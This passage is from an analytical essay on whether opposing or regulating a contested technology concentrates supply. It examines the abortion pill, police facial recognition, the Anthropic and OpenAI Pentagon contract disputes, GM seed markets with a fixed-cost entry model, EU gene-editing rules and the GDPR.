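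Control moved from a multinational that didn't want to sell the drug to small companies that existed to sell it. Danco was more secretive than Hoechst and kept its investors' names private, so it was in one sense less accountable, but it was a much better supplier for women who wanted the pill. In China, Roussel's refusal led to more suppliers. Ulmann writes that Roussel won approval there in 1988 but, with Hoechst opposed, sold so little that local firms made copies.

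Opponents of the pill have since changed their methods. They sued the FDA over its approval of the drug in 2022, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing. Ms. magazine reported that the Trump administration began a new review of the drug in the autumn of 2025. Although a company with only one product can ignore a boycott, a single ruling against that product could put it out of business.

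### Facial recognition for the police

Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of America's largest technology companies announced limits on supplying facial recognition to police. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its system, Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft said that it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed it.

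None of the companies that withdrew had much police business to give up. Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon, and a trial in Orlando had ended the year before. Most departments bought facial recognition from companies little known to the public, including NEC of Japan, Idemia of France, Cognitec of Germany and Rank One Computing of Colorado. Others used DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina firm that builds police systems around other companies' algorithms. The match that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 came from a DataWorks system running algorithms from NEC and Rank One.

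NEC does not fit the theory well. It is a huge company with many products, so by the calculation above it should have been easy to pressure. But it sells mainly to governments and businesses, and American protesters had few of its products to boycott. The effect of a protest seems to depend on whether the company's other customers care about the controversy, and most of NEC's did not.

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, grew the most conspicuously. It had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Clearview said about 2,400 American law enforcement agencies were using its service in 2020, and 3,100 by 2022. The company's own counts may include agencies where only one officer tried the service.

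The evidence that an unscrupulous firm replaced the scrupulous ones that left is weak. Clearview was already growing quickly before June 2020, and it offered something that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had never sold, a search of faces from across the open web. Most police departments that bought Clearview were not replacing Amazon's Rekognition. Nobody publishes reliable shares of the police market, so we can't calculate how concentrated it was before and after the withdrawals. The withdrawals probably did little to concentrate supply, because the three firms supplied so little. They may have had a larger effect on potential competition, since Amazon or Microsoft could have become a serious rival to NEC and Idemia.

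City governments went further than the companies. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Police can't get around these bans by switching suppliers, but they can ask another force to run the search. The *Washington Post* found in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked neighbouring forces to do this at least five times, and Austin police at least thirteen times. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022. In 2025 the *Post* reported that a private camera network there had been sending officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person.

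The San Francisco ban seems to have greatly reduced the city police's use of facial recognition, since a handful of searches in five years is far fewer than a department would make with its own system. The ban does not bind federal agents. In 2025 immigration officers began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street from their faces. A Department of Homeland Security inventory published in January 2026 lists NEC as the supplier. Congress had still not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for.

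### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

The pressure on Google over military work came from its own staff. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and losing a few sought-after engineers could easily have cost Google more. Its parent company took in more than $130 billion that year.

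After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company that had grown by working for intelligence agencies, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also won contracts. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. This fits the sceptics' sequence quite well. Palantir has no consumer products to boycott, and people who object to military work are unlikely to take a job there. The company has become much more important to the Pentagon than Google was in 2018.

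Palantir later built Anthropic's model, Claude, into Maven. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. But the Pentagon's classified work came to rely on Claude.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court record of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and on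 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic refused two uses of its model but would have gone on selling it for others, whereas Hoechst withdrew its product. According to the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic was willing to continue under its existing contract, or to end it and help with the transition. The customer then rejected Anthropic as a supplier.

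OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day the ultimatum expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the terms as stricter than Anthropic's. The company lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps its own safety software in place, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not provide.

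The contract's wording is weaker than that list. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It prohibits the system from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even where the law allowed such a weapon. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published passages are less clear on this than OpenAI's explanation, and a court might read them differently.

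On surveillance, OpenAI, the replacement supplier, moved towards the position of the firm it replaced. Wording it added during the QuitGPT boycott rules out deliberately tracking Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other military intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. The word "deliberately" is open to interpretation, but the final terms were clearly stricter than those of a supplier with no scruples.

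The number of suppliers then rose. By 1 May the Pentagon had made agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of these companies mainly provide computing infrastructure, so the agreements don't cover eight competing models. By the end of August the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The platform is open to 3 million people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026).

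Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Brandi Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon doesn't publish each model's share of the classified work, but if three models now split it equally, the HHI has fallen from 10,000 to 3,333. The Pentagon had hired four AI companies well before the dispute, so it would probably have used more models eventually, but Anthropic's refusal seems to have hastened the change.

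Concentration among suppliers therefore fell, the opposite of what the warning predicts. Yet the Pentagon gained control because it no longer needed any one company's permission. When Claude was the only model on its classified systems, Anthropic could block a use through its conditions. A company that tries to impose a similar condition today competes with several others that have accepted DW's reported standard of "lawful operational use". The C4 and HHI don't capture this change because they measure only concentration among sellers, not the power of a single large buyer.

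The courts have not settled whether the Pentagon may punish a supplier for such conditions. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the government, finding that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

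On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government. If the September decision stands, other companies will have a strong reason not to set any conditions. The sceptics' fear about which suppliers remain would then be more realistic, because the government itself would be removing those with scruples.

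### Delays, costs and promises

A campaign that fails to stop a product can still delay it, make it more expensive or persuade later suppliers to accept limits. The abortion pill provides the clearest evidence of delay. Women in Britain could get it from 1991 and women in Sweden from 1992, three and four years after France, while American women had to wait twelve years. The drug and the company were the same, so the comparison suggests that the much stronger American opposition mattered a great deal. But the boycott threat can't account for all of the difference, because the first Bush administration also restricted imports and Danco's search for a manufacturer took years.

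The threat of an American boycott also delayed the pill in countries where the boycotters had little support. Spain had already contracted for supplies when Roussel suspended sales in 1988. Yet *The Life of the Abortion Pill in the United States* (Hogan 2000) lists Spain, Germany and six other European countries where the drug became available only in 1999, after Exelgyn had taken over. For about a decade, American campaigners helped decide what women in other countries could have, because they could threaten the company that owned the supply.

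The military cases show much shorter delays. Maven continued through Google's departure. Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon intended, with about 90% of the classified work moved by 10 September, a week after the 180-day deadline. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The removal therefore took about seven months.

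Officials say the change did no harm. Michael told reporters that soldiers using Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had obvious reasons to say so, and the Pentagon has not published the cost of the migration. In May, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. If so, at least one agency thought Anthropic had something other suppliers couldn't match.

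Companies' promises to stay out of a market have had mixed results. Amazon extended its pause on police facial recognition indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft went beyond its original promise in 2024 by prohibiting American police departments from using its OpenAI-based cloud service for facial recognition. IBM, however, took a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise, which had covered only general-purpose products.

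There is less evidence that companies that stayed in the market adopted the same limits. Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses, but it did so to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, is a better example of voluntary restraint. In 2019 it accepted its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras, and it followed that advice until December 2025, when it began a trial of the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada.

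Google kept its promise for about as long. A week after telling staff it would leave Maven, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Employees had less influence by April 2024, when Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. It received its Pentagon contract five months later.

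## How safety rules won by opponents affect small producers: genetically modified crops

Google could drop its promise because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Opponents of a technology therefore often prefer a law that makes every company prove its product safe before selling it, since such a law also binds companies that boycotts can't hurt. The usual objection is that large companies can comply with such laws far more easily than small ones, so a safety rule can protect the firms its supporters most distrust. Critics of AI licensing make the same argument.

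Genetically modified (GM) crops are probably the best-documented test of whether refusing a technology concentrates control over it. Scientists make them by inserting a gene, often from another species, directly into a plant so that it survives a weedkiller or poisons the insects that eat it. From the late 1990s, opponents won very strict rules or bans in Europe and much of Africa. The United States also required approvals but granted far more of them. Over the same years, a few companies came to dominate much of the world's seed trade.

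### Why a fixed cost leaves fewer firms

Suppose that getting a new crop approved costs $15 million. To recover the money from one year's sales, a company that sells enough seed for 10 million acres has to charge an extra $1.50 an acre, while a company that sells enough for 100,000 acres has to charge an extra $150. Farmers won't pay a hundred times more for the same safety tests, so the smaller company may never apply for approval.

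Economists have a standard model of how many firms such a market can support. The price falls in a straight line as total output Q rises, so that P = a − bQ. Here a is the price at which nobody buys and b is how steeply the price falls with each extra unit. Every firm has the same unit cost, c, and pays a fixed cost, F, to enter. Each then chooses its output, taking the output of the others as given. With n firms in the market, each earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before paying the fixed cost. New firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F, which gives

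n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

If a − c is 100, b is 1 and F is 100, the market supports 100/10 − 1 = 9 firms. Each has a ninth of the sales, so the HHI is about 1,111. If a safety rule raises F to 400, the market supports only 100/20 − 1 = 4 firms, and the HHI rises to 2,500. Each remaining firm sells twice as much as before, but total output falls from 90 to 80, and the gap between price and unit cost doubles from 10 to 20.

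The four remaining firms don't profit from this, because the higher fixed cost takes up all their extra earnings. A firm gains only if it can comply more cheaply than the others. One that could meet the new rule for 300 instead of 400 would make a profit of 100. A firm may therefore have good reason to support a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983.

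In the same year Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked as a regulator in Washington, described the kind of alliance that can result. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws banning shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers liked those laws too, because they then had no legal competition on Sundays. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers made money from it. With GM crops, the environmental campaigners would be the Baptists and some large seed or pesticide companies would be the bootleggers. But the fact that a company gained from a rule isn't evidence that it helped bring it about.

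### What approval costs, and who has obtained it

Estimates of the cost of meeting safety rules vary widely. The OECD's *Structural changes in the seed industry* cites an academic estimate of $6 million to $15 million for a GM maize trait, the inserted characteristic that makes the seed valuable. An industry-commissioned study put the figure at $35 million, and some executives said $100 million. The cost is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear which tests a careful company would have run anyway.

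According to the industry's study, the $35 million was 26% of the total cost of bringing a new GM crop to market. The other 74% was also mostly fixed, and it would remain even if governments abolished every safety rule. In the model above, cutting F by 26% in a market with four firms raises n to about 4.8, not quite enough for a fifth firm. On these figures, approval costs matter but are far from the main reason so few companies develop GM crops.

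Even so, American approvals look much as critics of regulation would expect. By 2000, about 18 companies and universities had won approval for at least one GM plant. They included Cornell University and several small biotechnology companies, such as Calgene, which sold the first GM food, a slow-ripening tomato, in 1994. From 2001 to May 2014, only about 13 won approval. Of the 21 most recent approvals in that period, 15 went to four companies (Monsanto, Pioneer, Syngenta and Bayer). The number of independent agricultural biotechnology companies fell from about 600 in 1996 to 250 in 2006. The four largest seed and biotechnology firms increased their share of the world market from 32.5% in 2000 to 53.9% in 2009.

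These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The last pair are worldwide market shares, which have the problems described earlier. Many of the companies that disappeared had sold themselves to larger ones, as some founders had always intended. The four largest makers of farm chemicals also increased their share over the same nine years, from 41% to 62.5%. This similarity suggests that something besides the campaign against GM crops contributed to the concentration. The comparison is imperfect, though, because chemicals face strict safety rules of their own and some of the same companies sell both seeds and chemicals.

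Delay may do more damage than the fees. In 2010, George Norton and two other economists estimated that quadrupling the regulatory costs of a virus-resistant tomato in the Philippines would reduce the present value of its net returns by 7%, while a three-year delay would reduce it by 93%. At the study's discount rate of 5% a year, receiving the same money three years late would reduce its value by only about 14%. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause, such as sales that the developer never recovers, so the figure may not apply to other crops.

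The fixed-cost model leaves out time, but waiting is harder for a company with nothing else to sell. In the United States the average decision on a GM crop took 5.9 months in the five years after 1994 and 13.9 months in the next five. Officials mainly blamed a shortage of staff. If they were right, hiring more reviewers could have helped small applicants without weakening any safety tests. Field trials and other preparation take much longer than the decision. The OECD cites an average of almost 2,500 days for the whole American process and 1,800 for the European one, though the two figures don't cover quite the same steps.

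Customers' refusal narrowed the industry in a different way, by discouraging companies from developing certain crops. Tomatoes and potatoes accounted for 16 of the 54 American approvals before 2001, but neither crop gained another by May 2014. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) describes how McDonald's, the largest buyer of potatoes, decided not to use Monsanto's GM potatoes, partly because activists were threatening to picket its restaurants. Monsanto then dropped the potatoes. It had already paid for the approvals, so the regulatory cost can't explain that decision. Companies concentrated instead on maize, soybeans and cotton, which few shoppers think about because they mostly go into animal feed, oil and cloth. Those crops cover vast areas, so they also suit companies that need large sales to recover a fixed cost.

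### A monopoly without a patent

The clearest case of a safety rule creating market power comes from India. In 2002 the government approved Bollgard, a cotton sold by a joint venture between Monsanto and the Indian seed company Mahyco. Bollgard contains a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) searched Indian patent records and found no patent in force on the gene, so any Indian company could legally breed it into its own cotton.

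Each new variety containing the Bt gene needed its own safety approval before it could be sold, even though regulators had already examined the gene. A competitor could repeat the tests, at a cost of millions of rupees, or pay Monsanto and Mahyco for access to the data they had already submitted. Almost all competitors chose to pay for access. Monsanto and Mahyco had a virtual monopoly until 2006, when the government approved Bt cotton from two other developers, one at an Indian institute and one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Graff et al. call this power to exclude competitors a "control right". It comes from the safety approval and works much like a patent.

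In this case the rule seems to have caused the concentration quite directly, because there was no patent, the usual alternative explanation. But the monopoly depended on a detail of the rule. Without making Indian cotton any less safe, regulators could have examined the gene once and then let any company use it, or made the first applicant share its data at a fair price.

Graff and colleagues write that the new competitors provided significant competition, but the OECD's *New evidence on market concentration* cites experts who put Monsanto's share of India's Bt cotton at 90–95% in 2009–10. By then Monsanto had moved to Bollgard II, a second version with an additional gene. The approval rules may have given the company its early lead, but it seems to have kept that lead because its product was better.

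The same economists argue more broadly that governments could have regulated GM plants much as they regulated new seeds, with few hurdles and a large role for public breeders. Most instead treated them like pesticides, whose makers have long used safety rules against each other. As a result, the rules often depend on how a breeder made a plant rather than what the plant does. American companies can sell crops that tolerate certain weedkillers without a GM approval if the tolerance comes from a mutation, while a comparable GM crop has to go through the whole approval process.

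They suggest that large companies tolerated or even favoured this system because it kept out newcomers. Zilberman and his co-authors similarly expect large biotechnology companies to support stricter procedures than small ones do. Both arguments rest mainly on who stood to gain, with little evidence of actual lobbying, but *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that Monsanto executives had visited Vice-President George H. W. Bush in 1986 to ask for regulation of their industry. They wanted the government's approval to reassure the public, which is a different motive from shutting out competitors, although the same rule could do both.

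### Patents, mergers and cotton

The case against blaming safety rules is mostly about patents. Before 1970 public institutions did most American crop breeding, and farmers often replanted part of their harvest. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023) traces how that changed. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered living organisms. A 1985 ruling extended them to GM traits in crops, and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that companies could patent new plant varieties too. Farmers can't legally save patented seed for the next season, and other breeders need a licence to use it.

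Companies then had good reason to spend heavily on research, and the seven largest raised their spending on crop improvement from less than $2 billion in 1990 to more than $7 billion by 2014. Between 1990 and 2020, American seed prices for maize, soybeans and cotton, which farmers grow mostly from GM seed, rose 463%, while the prices of farm products rose 56%. In 2018–20 two companies, Bayer and Corteva, supplied the seed for 72% of the country's maize acres and 66% of its soybean acres.

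Patents encouraged mergers because a GM trait is useless without a good crop variety to put it in. Companies that owned traits therefore wanted to buy seed companies, and those that sold weedkiller wanted seeds for crops that could survive it. Monsanto already sold the weedkiller Roundup when it introduced Roundup Ready soybeans in 1996, and over the next two years it bought several seed companies. It acquired two of them, Calgene and DeKalb, during patent lawsuits. Both had already won American approval for their own GM crops, so the approval process did not end their independence.

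The OECD doubts that regulatory costs can explain the industry's more recent mergers, because the GM seed market grew strongly after 1996 and a given approval cost should therefore have left room for more companies over time. In the model, if a market has four times as many customers, b falls to a quarter of its former value, and an F of 400 supports nine firms again.

One reason the seed industry has become more concentrated is that research spending is a fixed cost that companies set for themselves. In a larger market each company gains more from a better product, so they all spend more on research and a newcomer has to match them. When researchers interviewed executives at nine seed companies, most named the rising cost of research as a main cause of consolidation. This was true even of companies selling vegetable seed, where GM technology hardly mattered. The executives also mentioned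 regulation. The OECD concludes that regulatory costs may keep concentration higher than it would otherwise be without being the reason for its recent increase.

Market share records go back further for American cotton than for most crops, because the government has published each variety's share for decades. In the early 1970s public breeders supplied about 16% of the cotton seed that farmers planted. By 1992 they supplied 1%, two years before anyone sold a GM food and four years before the first GM cotton, so the cost of approving GM crops can't have caused this decline.

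The leading private company, Delta & Pine Land, was also growing before GM cotton arrived. One of its conventional varieties had 17% of the market in 1991, and the company bought two competitors in 1994. It then put Monsanto's insect-resistance gene into its cotton, and by 2000 it had almost 80% of the market. GM technology probably helped a great deal with the last part of this rise, though it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the gene's approval and how much from its patent.

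The American cotton seed market later became less concentrated, which suggests that the rules don't make a monopoly inevitable. A firm with almost 80% of a market contributes more than 6,000 points to the HHI by itself. By 2017 the HHI for American cotton seed was 2,474, although nearly all cotton was GM by then and companies still needed the same approvals. Bayer, Dow and a smaller company, Americot, had all taken customers from Delta & Pine Land. Competition policy probably helped. When Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007, the Department of Justice required Monsanto to sell another seed company and to let other companies combine its traits with those of its competitors. By 2014 these combinations covered about 35% of the cotton acreage.

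Monsanto's control of the traits lasted longer than Delta & Pine Land's control of the seed. In 2011, 94% of American cotton acres were planted with cotton carrying a version of Monsanto's Roundup Ready trait. Traits were also more concentrated than seed in Canadian canola, a kind of rapeseed. In 2014 three companies supplied the weedkiller-tolerance traits for nearly all of it, with shares of 65%, 25% and 10%. That gives an HHI, a measure of market concentration, of 4,950, compared with 2,750 for canola seed in 2013.

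### What a comparison of 91 markets can test

If GM technology or the rules around it concentrate seed markets, places where farmers plant GM seed should have fewer and larger suppliers. The OECD tested this with a regression on 91 markets in 2016, each covering one crop in one country, and controlled for market size and for lasting differences between crops and between countries. Markets with GM seed scored about 530 points higher on the HHI, a measure of market concentration, than otherwise similar markets. The standard error was 410 points, so the true difference could plausibly range from about 300 points lower to 1,350 points higher.

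That range is too wide for the result to count as evidence of no effect. An increase of 1,350 points would move a market from the bottom of the American "moderately concentrated" band well into the highly concentrated one. But the regression is evidence against a confident claim that GM seed always brings a large rise in concentration, since many markets without it are just as concentrated.

| Seed market, 2016 | Do farmers plant GM seed? | HHI |
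|---|---|---|
| Maize, United States | Yes | 2,614 |
| Maize, South Africa | Yes | 4,448 |
| Maize, France | No | 1,468 |
| Maize, Denmark | No | 4,688 |
| Rapeseed, Canada (2017) | Yes | 3,475 |
| Rapeseed, Poland | No | 1,208 |
| Rapeseed, Denmark | No | 4,225 |
| Sugar beet, Germany | No | 4,762 |

The regression is much less useful for judging safety rules. It measures whether farmers used GM seed, not how strict or expensive the rules were, so a country that banned GM maize counts the same as one where nobody sold it. Because the regression controls for differences between countries, it also removes the effect of any national rule that applies equally to all crops.

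A more serious problem is that the companies are international. If the cost of American approvals pushes two seed companies to merge, Hungarian farmers who have never planted a GM seed also lose a supplier. Concentration then rises in both groups of markets, so comparing them does not reveal the increase. This is a realistic worry because Syngenta and DuPont were each among the ten largest maize breeders in 31 of the 32 countries in the data.

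The data also had little variation. All three cotton markets used GM seed, as did every soybean market except Ukraine's, where it was illegal but some farmers seem to have planted it anyway. And the regression covers a single year, so it can't show whether concentration rose after a country changed its rules. A better test, which nobody appears to have done, would follow many countries from before 1996, measure the cost and length of their approvals, and count the owners of traits as well as the sellers of seed.

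### Who gained from Europe's refusal

Opponents of GM crops won most in Europe. The European Union (EU) practically stopped approving them in the late 1990s, and its farmers still grow very few. Some chemical companies plausibly benefited. Insect-resistant crops need less insecticide, and Zilberman and his co-authors cite an estimate that GM seeds had replaced about 10% of farm chemical sales by around 2000. Many of the companies losing those sales were European, while most GM developers were American. Zilberman and his co-authors argue that the chemical companies may have supported restrictions at least until they could catch up.

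Several of Europe's chemical companies were developing GM crops themselves, which weakens the argument that commercial interests were behind the bans. AgrEvo, a joint venture between Hoechst and another German company, won ten American approvals between 1995 and 1998. *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) cites earlier research that European farmers and biotechnology companies were as eager for the technology as American ones. It attributes the bans mainly to public opposition, which grew during the scandal over "mad cow" disease and had time to organise because European approvals took so long. On present evidence, public opponents seem to have won the bans largely by themselves, even if some businesses that stood to gain were pleased.

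European plant breeders are more likely to have gained from Europe's refusal of GM crops. NPZ and DSV, two German firms, are among the leading sellers of rapeseed in Europe but are absent from Canada, where farmers use GM varieties. Had Europe adopted GM rapeseed, both would probably have had to license traits from Bayer or Monsanto or lose customers. The rapeseed markets of Poland, Britain and Germany are all much less concentrated than Canada's, which fits this explanation, but Denmark's is more concentrated. The refusal did not keep the multinationals out of Europe's maize market, because they sold conventional seed there.

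So Europe's refusal may have spread control over the supply of some crops more widely within Europe. But many African governments banned GM crops partly to protect their exports to Europe, and Mexico withdrew permission for GM soybeans in 2012 after honey producers warned that they could lose European customers. As with the American boycott of the abortion pill, people in rich countries helped decide what people elsewhere could use.

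Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019 and would have added another $69 billion without any bans. Poor countries would have gained most, because their farmers have fewer other ways to control pests. The exact sum is uncertain because it depends on banned crops performing abroad as the model predicts. The estimate also doesn't separate farmers' gains from those of seed companies. European consumers gained control over what their own farmers grew, but much less over what entered their food chain, because European livestock went on eating imported GM feed.

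### Europe's new rules on gene editing

Gene editing has reopened the argument over GM rules. Unlike older GM methods, it can change a plant's existing genes without adding any from another species, and it is cheaper. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted to relax the rules for these plants, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

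The new regulation divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGT) into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, a company can sell them much like any other plant, although it must label the seed. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need full GM approval and which member states can ban farmers from growing. According to the European Commission, the rules apply from 17 July 2028.

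Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) describes this as a move from regulating how a breeder made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up. That is close to what Graff and his co-authors wanted. If approval costs kept small breeders out, the change should let many of them in. Europe will be a much better test of this than the old comparisons between countries.

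The test will be imperfect because the EU kept the strict rules for some traits. MEPs insisted that plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide be kept out of category 1, however small the genetic change. KWS's *Genome editing* calls the new law significant progress but notes that these traits have brought farmers in other countries large gains in productivity. The largest companies are also strongest in these traits. A small breeder that wants to compete with them on these traits in Europe will still need a full approval.

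The cost of category 1 is also undecided, because the Commission is still working out what evidence a developer must supply. In a consultation response of 23 September, Robinson and Antoniou (2026), *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou, PhD, Professor Emeritus*, argue that the law's criteria for category 1 are not adequate by themselves. Robinson's group campaigns against GM crops. More tests might catch real problems, but each one adds to the fixed cost, which is a greater burden for a small company than for Bayer.

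Many opponents now worry more about patents than about safety. The Parliament voted in 2024 to ban patents on these plants, but negotiators removed the ban. Some members tried to restore most of it in June 2026, but their amendments failed because they needed a majority of all members, not just of those voting. Christophe Clergeau, a French socialist member, had warned that smaller seed companies would be at the mercy of large patent holders. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farming, and Arche Noah, an Austrian seed-saving group, made similar arguments. Arche Noah counts about 2,000 patent applications worldwide involving the new techniques.

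About a third of European patent applications for GM plants come from small and medium-sized firms, according to a European Patent Office spokeswoman cited in Science|Business' *Concerns about patentability of genetic traits linger*. This shows that small companies invent things, but not that they stay independent. Calgene had patents and still lost its independence. A patent can make a small company more attractive to a buyer, and a larger company can afford many more lawsuits.

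Instead of a ban, the regulation requires developers to declare relevant patents when they apply for category 1, and lets them promise to license those patents on fair terms. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) also lists a voluntary code of conduct, an expert group and a study of the effects of patents. The Commission may propose new laws if it finds, among other things, that the seed market has become more concentrated. But its first study is due within a year of the law's entry into force on 16 July 2026, a year before companies can use the new rules. That is too early to measure their effect on the market, so a later assessment will matter much more.

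The opponents kept some control over use. Organic farmers are not allowed to plant either category, and labels on seed bags let other farmers avoid both. But the opponents lost the measure they thought most important for control over supply. If the seed industry becomes more concentrated after 2028, critics of strict safety rules will have to explain why cheaper approval didn't prevent it.

### Did Europe's privacy law concentrate the web?

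Researchers have measured the effect of another European rule, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), more precisely. Privacy campaigners had strongly supported the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. It has no approval process like the one for GM crops, but it imposes legal and technical costs that a small company may struggle to meet.

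In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the HHI rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook, whose relative shares grew.

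A website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, so it had a reason to keep well-known vendors and drop those it couldn't easily check. Small vendors lost customers even if they had paid to comply, a mechanism that differs somewhat from the one in the fixed-cost model. The study measured how many websites used each vendor, not how much the vendor earned, so it may understate or overstate the change in economic power.

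By the end of 2018, websites overall were again using about as many vendors as before, and concentration had returned to roughly its earlier level. The law's effects persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have relaxed elsewhere once they saw that large fines weren't coming. If so, the small vendors recovered partly because the law was doing less than its supporters had hoped.

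The GDPR did more lasting damage to phone apps. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. A website can reinstate a vendor in an afternoon, but a developer who has abandoned an app, or a seed company that has sold itself to Monsanto, is unlikely to return when the rules are relaxed.

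## What happens when governments stop funding contested research

When the public objects to a line of scientific research, governments often stop funding it but leave it legal for anyone with private money. This is narrower than the GDPR, which applied to every company that handled Europeans' personal data, whoever funded it.

When a government stops funding contested research, some researchers stop work and others turn to companies or wealthy donors. An American scientist who uses federal money to experiment on people needs an ethics committee's approval and has to report to the funding agency, which may also require the scientist to share data. A privately funded scientist may not have to do any of this unless another law requires it. Companies also usually want exclusive rights to a product they can sell. A funding ban could therefore end the more open research in a field while more secretive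 research continues.

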